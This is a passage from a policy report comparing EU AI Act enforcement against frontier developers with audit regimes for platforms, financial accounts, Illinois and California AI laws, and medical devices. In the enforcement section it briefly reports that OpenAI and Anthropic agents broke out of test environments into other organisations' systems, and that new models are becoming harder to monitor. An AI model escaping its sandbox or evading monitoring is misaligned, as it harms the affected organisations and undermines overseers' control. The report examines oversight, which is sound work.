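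### Urgent measures

Article 5 of the European Commission's implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

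The laboratory's report could have its most immediate effect here, because Article 5 does not require an evaluation by the Commission. A written warning, a failure rate six times the company's own limit and an unchanged model would make a strong initial case that the company had not reduced the risk as Article 55 requires. The case would be stronger if the company had left the result out of its Model Report.

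The company could, however, challenge the legal basis for interim measures. They appear only in the implementing regulation, not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the Act. The Commission adopted that regulation under clauses that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and proceedings, and the company might argue that such a regulation cannot create a new power to ban a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw models, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency.

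The regulation also sets no maximum duration for interim measures. A company whose main product is off the market will want to know when the ban ends, so a well-drafted order would include an end date or a test the model has to pass.

### How large a fine can be

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company in the example had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that.

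The 7% figure in some news reports about the AI Act is the maximum fine for practices the Act prohibits outright, and does not apply to a developer that fails to reduce a frontier model's risks. For example, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover for breaking the new ban on "nudification" apps.

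The Commission can fine a company for breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, or refusing access for an evaluation. Those rules include Article 55, so the Commission can fine a company for failing to reduce a risk, even though it cannot use point (a) of Article 93 to correct that failure. It can do this without an Article 92 evaluation, although it would need good evidence.

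The Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The laboratory's report would help a lot, because a company that received a written warning two weeks before the release cannot easily claim that it did not know. To set the fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the company made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

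The maximum fine may not deter a rich company with close competitors. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue, and a company might expect to lose more than that by delaying an important model for two months. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in other EU laws grow with each day of non-compliance, but sets no rate or ceiling for them. The threat of losing access to the EU market is probably more persuasive than the fine.

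### How a case proceeds

The Commission does not need to open formal proceedings to request information, evaluate a model or request measures. Under Articles 5 to 10 of the implementing regulation, proceedings are the route to a possible fine:

1. **Opening.** The Commission decides to start proceedings over particular conduct.
2. **Preliminary findings.** It tells the company what it thinks the company did wrong.
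3. **Access to the file.** The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see everything else too, except internal documents of the authorities, but may not share it with the company.
4. **Reply.** The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but can extend the deadline if the company asks in time and gives good reasons.
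5. **Decision.** The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case.

These articles set no deadline for the Commission to issue its findings or reach a decision. If it sent its findings on 1 September 2027, the company might have to reply by 22 September, but the Commission could then take a year to decide.

Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for an investigation agrees that the company under investigation may get access to them. If the Commission asks an evaluator to mark the confidential parts of its report and the evaluator does not, the Commission may treat the whole report as non-confidential. An evaluator that had help from someone inside the company should consider what the report reveals about that person before sending it.

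The Commission can reopen a case it has closed. Possible reasons under the regulation include ineffective measures, broken commitments, misleading information and a significant change in the model's risks. A company that got its case closed by promising a fix therefore still has a reason to make the fix work.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing infringement, the period starts when the infringement ends. If the company repairs its safeguards on 1 June 2027, the Commission has until 1 June 2032. An information request on 1 March 2030 would restart the five years, moving the deadline to 1 March 2035. Further requests could extend it again, but normally not beyond 1 June 2037, ten years after the infringement ended. Time the case spends before the Court of Justice does not count.

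### Whether anyone has to judge the response

The AI Office does not approve Model Reports, and neither the Act nor the Code gives it a deadline for reading or answering them. Under Article 89, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it "may take the necessary actions" to monitor providers, including by checking whether they follow approved codes. A provider that hears nothing after sending its report cannot tell whether the AI Office found its explanation convincing or has not yet read it.

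A formal complaint could force the question, but the laboratory has no right to make one. The Commission opened three channels in summer 2026, which PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes:

- **The channel for downstream providers.** Companies that build AI systems on a model can complain that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves and explain why they qualify.
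- **The general complaints tool.** Individuals and organisations can use it, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, the very duties that matter here.
- **The whistleblower tool.** People with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously. The laboratory's staff might qualify as individuals, but it is no channel for the laboratory itself.

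The Commission promises to examine a downstream provider's complaint confidentially and to tell the provider if the complaint is ineligible, but it sets no deadline for a decision. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the provider can comment before the Commission closes them. The laboratory would not have this right, even if the whole case was based on its work.

The laboratory could act indirectly through a hospital software company that uses the model. The company could include the laboratory's findings in its own complaint, although it might hesitate to antagonise an important supplier. The Future of Life Institute suggests that anyone can also complain about a breach of the Act to a national market surveillance authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers over models. The institute acknowledges that nobody has confirmed whether such complaints can concern models.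 Even if they can, the authority could ask the Commission only when it needs help with its own work, such as checking a medical system that uses the model.

It would make sense to give evaluators a limited right to complain. It could apply only to those who tested the model under the Code, and only to findings that might make a risk unacceptable. After a complaint, the AI Office would have to say within a fixed time whether it intended to act. Only a few dozen organisations are qualified, so the extra work should be manageable.

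### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission started using its formal powers in late August. It sent one set of requests, about safety, to developers of the most advanced models. Another set, which received most of the attention, went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq explains that these requests concerned copyright and training data, and that the companies had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal dialogues.

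Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of frontier models received additional questions about Article 55.

Under Article 91, the provider of a model "shall supply the information requested", although the article's title could mislead a company into thinking that it need not answer. For AI systems, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company may ignore, from requests by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models.

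OpenAI and Anthropic then came under closer scrutiny because their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. The Commission's requests covered the same subjects as August's safety requests.

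These October requests may not have been separate from the August ones. When Virkkunen described the sequence to Portuguese journalists in November, she mentioned a request to all the leading companies in August and specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Her questions included which models had caused the incidents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

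In the same conversation, Virkkunen told ECO and the other journalists that the AI Act requires the use of outside experts to test very capable models. Her claim goes further than the text of Article 55, and a company that has not signed the Code would probably contest it in court.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the Commission's requests for information arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any measures, binding commitments or fines against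 either company.

Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to go further. Uuk describes an open letter in which they urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The Commission may also face political pressure not to do so. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a case against OpenAI or Anthropic could increase the tension.

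### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence because the incidents happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models still in research or development, and another clause generally excludes research, testing and development before release. Lawyers who think the Act covers only models already on the market can cite both provisions.

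The Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico claimed authority only over a model that escapes and affects the EU market, not over ordinary testing. Bloomberg's sources made another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The official's argument makes practical sense, because a model that is attacking other companies' servers is no longer a matter for its developer alone. But the argument is hard to support from the definition, which depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market and does not mention the model's effects.

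Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests under real-world conditions. This exception may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such tests as trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The Commission has two better arguments. The first is that a model already on sale does not become a research model again because its developer runs another test on it. This is probably one reason the Commission asked which models were involved. If any were on the EU market at the time, the exclusion for unreleased models would not protect the company for those models.

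The other argument rests on the duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce risks from a model's development. Once a company sells the model in the EU, the Commission could investigate how it handled those earlier risks. But this argument would not cover a model that the company never releases.

The dispute mainly affects when the Commission can act on the laboratory's finding. The Commission probably could not stop the company before 18 January. Both sides agree that the Act applies after the release, and the Commission can then use the earlier warning as evidence, but it may be too late to prevent the harm.

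### Whether the AI Office can keep up

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has roughly 40 people in its safety unit and now also has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

As a rough estimate, suppose ten developers each release three frontier models a year, and two specialists need three weeks to check each Model Report properly. That is 180 person-weeks a year, or about four full-time employees, which a unit of forty can manage. But if a contested case occupies ten people for 18 months, simultaneous cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would occupy half the unit, and the same specialists would also be needed for evaluations.

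The office could therefore read every report but pursue only a few cases to the end, so it will have to choose the ones that matter most. A developer warned about a less dramatic weakness may correctly guess that the office is busy with other cases. Evaluators can help by including the exact method, the number of attempts and the raw results, so that their reports are easy to check.

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office judges companies partly by criteria they wrote themselves, and that hiring more experts would not solve this if they still graded each company against its own definitions. Her example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite reporting that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests could measure how much monitoring had deteriorated, but they would not determine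 what level is acceptable.

The criticism is strongest when the AI Office reads a Model Report. The company in the example chose the 5% limit itself, and the laboratory's result would have passed if the company had chosen 35%. The office can still ask why 35% is acceptable and compare the limits that different companies set. If every other developer accepts no more than 5%, the one with the 35% limit would need to explain why its limit is higher.

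The criticism is weaker once the Commission uses its formal powers. Its experts can run their own tests, and it can require mitigation when there is a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, whatever limit the company has set, so a company cannot avoid Article 55 by writing a lenient Framework. But the AI Office can carry out only a few thorough evaluations a year, so for most models the company's own criteria will in practice determine whether its response was good enough.

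## Auditors paid by the company they check

Large online platforms in the EU and listed companies pay their own auditors, as AI developers usually pay their evaluators. The platforms must answer their auditor's recommendations within a month and give reasons for any they reject. Auditors of listed companies must warn the authorities if a company refuses to investigate suspected fraud. The AI Act has neither rule, and the Code requires a company only to explain how outside input affected its decision. Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028 but will not require them to answer the findings.

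### Who audits a large platform

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, which puts them in much the same position as frontier developers. Article 37 also requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the DSA's most significant innovations because it addresses the reliability of platforms' own reports.

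The auditor checks whether the platform meets the DSA's due-diligence duties and follows any DSA code of conduct it has signed. By contrast, nobody has to audit whether a developer that signed the AI Code of Practice follows it.

The platform chooses the auditor. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, the platform must first check that the auditor meets the conditions in Article 37:

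- The auditor has no conflict of interest with the platform or companies connected to it.
- It has not sold them other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and promises not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It has not done their DSA audits for more than 10 consecutive years.
- Its fee does not depend on the result.
- It has proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, objectivity and professional ethics.

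These conditions are more specific than the Code's ban on "financial, operational, or management dependence", but they are still open to interpretation. Accenture, for example, could argue that its work promoting Anthropic's tools is unrelated to the audited matters. It would then have to show that this work complies with the general ban on conflicts of interest, which is harder.

The audit report must name the members of the audit team and include a declaration of interests. It must also attach the contract between the platform and the auditor, with any changes made during the audit. An auditor that also did the previous audit must explain how it stayed objective. Readers of AI evaluations rarely learn this much about the terms on which the evaluator worked.

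### What the auditor may see

The platform must give the auditor access to all data needed for the audit, including personal data, and to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. Before the work starts, it must explain its internal controls, its relevant algorithms and who makes which decisions. The auditor chooses its own samples and writes its report without interference from the platform.

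These rights include interviews with staff, which Article 92 of the AI Act does not clearly provide for. They are also firmer than the access OpenAI gave Apollo Research, because OpenAI chose which employees Apollo could speak to. The contract must also include a procedure for settling disputes about the audit, which the AI Code lacks.

However, a DSA auditor has to test a platform's algorithms only if it has reasonable doubts or thinks a test is necessary. It must always test the platform's internal controls and analyse whether the platform complies with each duty. An auditor working this way at the company with the weak biological safeguards might read that the safeguards failed in 2 of 100 internal tests, find the paperwork in order, and never try to get past them. If the auditor also saw the outside laboratory's 30 failures, it would have an obvious reason for doubt and would need better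 evidence.

### What the auditor can conclude

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that do not change the conclusion |
| Negative | The platform did not comply |

For each conclusion, the auditor needs a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. If it cannot reach that level, it must explain why.

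The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the platform's legal duties, using the same three labels. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor examines 50 duties and reaches 46 positive conclusions, three that are positive with comments and one that is negative, the platform gets the same overall opinion as if it had failed all 50. This stops a platform from hiding a serious failure behind a good average, but it makes the overall opinion almost useless for comparing platforms.

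A more serious weakness is that the auditor has to base its criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. A platform with lenient benchmarks therefore starts with an advantage. The AI Office has the same problem when it reads a Model Report that relies on the developer's own risk limits.

The conclusion "positive with comments" is a partial remedy. An auditor could find that a company complied with a lenient limit and still recommend a stricter one. The company would then have to respond to the recommendation.

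### The one-month answer

If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. Article 37(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the platform to "take due account" of the recommendations. Within a month of receiving them, the platform must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify this and describe any alternative measures it has taken to address the non-compliance.

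The platform sends the Commission and the national regulator in the country where it is established the complete audit report and its response to the audit. It must publish both within three months of receiving the audit report, but may remove confidential information from the public version.

For example, X (2025), formerly Twitter, published an audit covering 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. According to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the auditor adopted its report on 1 September 2025, and X's answer is dated the same month. The DSA requires such an answer only when the opinion is not "positive".

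Annual audits are also slow. If X had broken a rule on the first day of that period, the auditor's report would have come a year later. X would have had until about 1 October 2025 to respond, and the public might have had to wait until 1 December. By then, a frontier developer could have replaced the model several times.

The DSA does not require the Commission to approve the implementation report or reply to it. But three provisions make it risky for a platform to write a bad report or none.

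The next audit must cover the platform's compliance with Article 37 for the previous audit, so the auditor has to check whether the platform produced an implementation report and justified any refusal to follow recommendations. A new auditor has no stake in the earlier recommendations, though the firm that made them would know them better.

The Commission can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the DSA, including Article 37. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

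The rules become much stricter once the Commission formally finds that a very large platform has breached its special duties. Under Article 75 of the Digital Services Act, the platform must submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of whether it carried out the plan's other measures. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, has a month to give its opinion on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient. The AI Act sets no such deadline for judging a developer's proposed fix.

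### What the platform audits have achieved

Nineteen providers published their first DSA audit reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The article criticizes the audits and calls for auditors, regulators and civil society to push for improvements. Among the useful disclosures, it singles out the compliance benchmarks that platforms had set for themselves. Outsiders can now see how demanding each platform's idea of compliance is and argue about it.

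Nobody is required to count how often platforms reject auditors' recommendations. The published answers make such a count possible, but it would need careful interpretation, because a platform can say it accepts a recommendation and then do very little, or reject one and adopt something better. A high acceptance rate would also mean less if the auditors had avoided recommending anything expensive.

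The effect on enforcement is harder to see. When the European Commission introduced the detailed rules, it expected the reports to be a valuable source of information for itself and national regulators. But its first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, did not start with an audit. The Commission opened that case in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, before X's *Independent Audit* (2024), the first under the DSA, came out at the end of August. The Commission does not have to reveal what first alerted it to a breach, so audits may have prompted other cases without outsiders knowing.

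A fair test of the system would be whether auditors' recommendations cause platforms to fix problems. The reports can show that a fix followed a recommendation, but not that the platform wouldn't have made it anyway. Still, the one-month rule puts a platform's refusal in writing, where the Commission can find it. This alone makes the rule worth copying for frontier models, with a shorter deadline before a release.

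### How the EU protects auditors of company accounts

Financial auditing has dealt with the same conflict of interest for much longer. Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 sets special rules for auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Shareholders normally appoint the auditor. The company's audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must generally offer them at least two candidates and say which it prefers.

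The company still pays, but the regulation limits how close the relationship can become:

- An audit firm can normally stay for 10 years. Member states may allow up to 20 if the company holds a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors.
- The firm may not do the company's bookkeeping, design its financial controls or sell it various other services.
- Fees for permitted other services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years.
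- If one client provides more than 15% of the auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the audit committee and discuss safeguards.

The 15% rule could help with AI evaluators. In the earlier example of a firm with an income of €4 million, a developer that paid it €2 million would provide 50% of its income and exceed the threshold. One that paid €200,000 would provide 5%. Exceeding the threshold leads first to a discussion and does not automatically end the contract, so the rule would not immediately put a small specialist firm out of business. But the firm and its client would have to explain why the dependence was acceptable.

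The regulation is most useful as a model for handling a company that ignores its auditor. Under Article 7, an auditor that suspects irregularities, such as fraud, must tell the company and invite it to investigate and take appropriate measures. If the company does not investigate, the auditor must inform the authorities designated by the member state. Article 12 also requires auditors to promptly tell the authorities that supervise the company about certain problems, including material breaches of the rules that govern its business and serious doubts about whether it can keep operating.

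An auditor that makes such a report in good faith does not break its duty of confidentiality. EU law also prevents a company from dismissing its auditor merely because they disagree about accounting or audit procedures.

If the AI Act had an equivalent rule, the biosecurity laboratory would first tell the company about the 30 failures. If the company refused to look into them, the laboratory would have to tell the AI Office, even if its contract had a confidentiality clause. At present, the laboratory does not have to report anything, and its contract may forbid it from doing so.

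A duty to alert the AI Office could make developers more guarded with evaluators. Developers already fear leaks, and an engineer may speak less freely to someone who might have to report the conversation. Financial auditors face the same problem, but the law gives them access to the company's records, so a company cannot hide problems for long by staying silent. The duty would work best if evaluators had a similar right of access.

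### How the audit of Wirecard failed

All these protections depend on the auditor noticing the problem. The German payments company Wirecard joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2018. It filed for insolvency in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist.

The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. Financial Times reporters had questioned the company's finances since 2015, and the newspaper later reported that EY had for several years failed to ask a bank in Singapore directly about large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there. EY relied instead on documents from Wirecard and from a trustee who was supposed to be holding the money. Asking the bank is a basic check, because a company can forge documents to show money it doesn't have.

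The German financial regulator, BaFin, made things worse by acting against outsiders who had warned about Wirecard. In February 2019 it temporarily banned investors from betting on a fall in the company's share price, and it later filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported on the company.

Later that year, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate the allegations. In April 2020, KPMG said it could not verify much of the company's reported business. EY then refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard collapsed within weeks.

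The company paid both EY and KPMG, so payment alone does not explain EY's failure. KPMG had a specific suspicion to investigate, and investors were waiting for its report. EY was doing a routine annual audit for a client it had known for years. Nobody can prove that EY would have been stricter if somebody else had paid, but a long and profitable relationship gives an auditor little reason to suspect its client.

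The case is a warning for AI evaluators who depend on the developer's own material. An evaluator who reads the developer's test results without running any of the tests independently is roughly like an auditor who accepts the client's copy of a bank statement without calling the bank.

In 2023, the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest entities for two years. The fine was small for a firm of EY's size, and the ban probably hurt more. Germany had already changed its law in 2021 to stop companies from keeping an auditor for more than 10 years and to make auditors liable for larger sums.

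### How the United States checks its auditors

American lawmakers drew a similar lesson from earlier scandals, above all the collapse of the energy company Enron. In 2002, they created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least every three years. Compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers provide most of its funding, so it does not have to please the audit firms.

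When the board criticises a firm's system of quality control, it first keeps that part of the inspection report confidential. The firm has 12 months to fix the defects to the board's satisfaction. If it fails, the board publishes the criticism, which gives the firm a strong reason to meet the deadline.

This deadline applies to the auditor, not to the company it audits. Another American rule, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, deals with companies that ignore their auditor. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and management does not put it right, the auditor must report to the board of directors. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. If it does not, the auditor must send its report to the Commission within another business day, whether or not it resigns.

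Either deadline could be adapted to frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an audit firm's accreditation. Its standards would need final government approval. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and research into how to make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them.

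Such a body could have reviewed EY's audit work at Wirecard before the company collapsed, if it had picked that audit to inspect. But Germany already had an audit regulator, and it did not prevent the fraud. Inspectors see only a sample of a firm's audits, usually after they are finished.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit without a compulsory answer

Illinois has gone further than the EU by requiring large AI developers to undergo an independent annual audit of their compliance with the state's safety and reporting duties. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois was the third state to impose such duties, after California and New York, and the first to require the audit. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan,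 *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows that the Illinois audit only partly resembles the DSA audit to which the law firm Cooley (2026) compares it.

The audit duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. A company that meets the definition later has 90 days.

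The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a consulting firm's income from helping customers use the developer's products. The Act does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, and it does not ban the auditor from selling the developer other services.

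The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who cannot keep notes may find it hard to defend a critical conclusion later.

The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but the field has barely begun to develop them for frontier AI. Until it does, two competent auditors could examine the same developer in quite different ways.

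The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements if needed. Illinois then gives the developer 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, whereas the DSA gives companies about the same time to answer an audit report. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency. The Act entitles the two authorities only to a redacted version, even on request, although another clause anticipates that they might hold an unredacted one.

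Suppose an auditor finds in 2028 that a developer released a model whose biological safeguards failed far more often than the developer's own framework allowed. The auditor recommends that someone outside the product team approve future releases. The developer publishes the report on the thirtieth day and does nothing else. It has met its duty to publish, and no provision requires it to accept or reject the recommendation.

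The developer could still face a penalty, because the Act also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. The Attorney General could use the auditor's report to sue over the release. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Bad publicity and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk are probably stronger deterrents. The ban would make it risky to claim falsely that the problem was fixed.

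The Illinois audit is also narrower than an evaluation under the Code. The auditor checks whether the developer kept the promises in its framework, but does not have to test the model or judge whether those promises were adequate. An auditor is therefore less likely to find a violation if the framework is vague.

If a future federal rule requires equally strict audits and incident reports, the state agency can designate it, and a developer can then comply with that rule instead of some of these duties. Complying with EU rules does not replace any of them.

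### California: checking the auditors first

California's two new laws concern the auditors themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom approved both on 9 September 2026.

AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may then offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

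Registered auditors may not accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, or do an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version banned them from working for the company for 12 months before or after the audit, but the legislature dropped that rule. The final law protects an auditor's employees if they blow the whistle, while the Illinois Act protects only the developer's staff.

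The law exempts licensed accounting firms from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because California's accountancy board already regulates them. This avoids duplication and will suit the large accounting firms. But the board would also have to investigate complaints about their AI audits, and it may have little experience testing whether a model can help make a pathogen.

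SB 813 deals with "independent verification organisations", the idea Fathom promotes. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same state agency must take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. The organisations it designates must report every year.

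*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. The digest does not mention any duty for developers to use the organisations that do these assessments or to respond to their findings.

An early version of SB 813 gave developers a reason to have a verifier certify their models. If a certified model later injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That version also required verifiers to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. Later versions dropped both provisions. Without the presumption, developers have less reason to hire a verifier, but they also cannot use a lenient certificate to defend themselves in court.

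California can discipline a bad auditor, and Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. Neither state requires developers to respond to an auditor's recommendations.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied on a promise from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this.

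The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump described it as "morally binding" and said he would name somebody to oversee it. The announced terms do not require a company to answer its auditor, and they do not assign an official to decide whether an answer is good enough. A company could legally ignore a warning, although its customers and shareholders might object if they found out.

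The accord could still be useful. A company that has promised to hire an auditor will find it awkward to refuse access altogether, and the board committee gives the auditor someone to report to above the head of product. But the accord would probably not replace the Illinois audit, because the state can designate only federal rules that require an audit.

### What the AI Act could borrow, and what it already has

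The same questions give quite different answers under each system:

| | Platforms (DSA) | Company accounts (EU) | Frontier AI in Illinois | Frontier AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | The platform | Shareholders, on the audit committee's advice | The developer | The developer, if it has signed the Code |
| Who pays | The platform | The company | The developer | Usually the developer, sometimes donors |
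| Access | All data necessary, staff and premises | The company's books and explanations from its managers | All materials reasonably necessary | "Adequate" access to the model and information |
| Deadline for an answer | One month | None in general, but the auditor must alert the authorities if the company does not investigate suspected irregularities | None | None, but the Model Report must explain how the findings influenced the decision |
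| Who checks the answer | The next auditor, and the Commission if it chooses | The auditor and the authorities it alerts | The Attorney General, if the developer broke the law | The AI Office, if it chooses |

The DSA's requirement of a written answer would be the easiest to add to the Code. A duty to alert the authorities would do more to help a laboratory whose warning the company has ignored, but it would need legislation if it is to override confidentiality agreements. The EU could also adopt Illinois's yearly check of whether a developer follows its own framework.

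The AI Act and the Code also do some things better than the systems they might copy. Under the Code, outsiders test the model itself, normally before its release, whereas DSA and Illinois auditors mostly review the past year. The Code also protects evaluators who publish findings after a release, while platform auditors rely on the company to publish their reports. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, and it can run its own tests if it doubts the evaluator or the company. Illinois can fine a developer but has no power under its Act to order a model's withdrawal.

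The two kinds of check could work together. Outside evaluators would test each new model, and once a year a different firm would check how the company had responded to a sample of their findings. If the evaluators had reported 40 serious weaknesses, the auditor could pick 15 at random, read the company's answers, and repeat the test wherever the company claimed to have fixed the problem. The company would still be paying both firms, but it could no longer assume that nobody would follow up on the evaluators' findings.

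## Certifiers, inspectors and accident investigators

A private certifier can keep a medical device off the EU market. Air accident investigators can only make recommendations, but the recipient must reply within 90 days, and the investigators then have 60 days to say whether the reply is adequate. Nuclear review teams return to a plant to check what it has done about their findings. The air accident system is the easiest of the three to adapt to frontier AI, because it doesn't require anyone to certify that something is safe.

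### Medical devices: a certifier that can refuse

Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, most medical devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays this body, much as an AI developer chooses its evaluator, but the body can refuse the certificate. If it later finds that the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the manufacturer corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

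Suppose a notified body discovers that an infusion pump sometimes doubles a patient's dose, and gives the manufacturer two months to repair the software. The manufacturer must make the repair, and the notified body judges whether it is good enough. If it is not, the manufacturer loses its certificate and can no longer sell the pump. National authorities can deal with the pumps already in hospitals, by ordering a recall if necessary.

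Each member state also has a public authority that assesses the notified bodies and can restrict or withdraw their right to issue certificates. The regulation, as adopted in 2017, makes it harder to shop for a lenient certifier. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals. The same lead auditor should not normally audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The AI Code of Practice has no comparable rules.

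### The PIP breast implants

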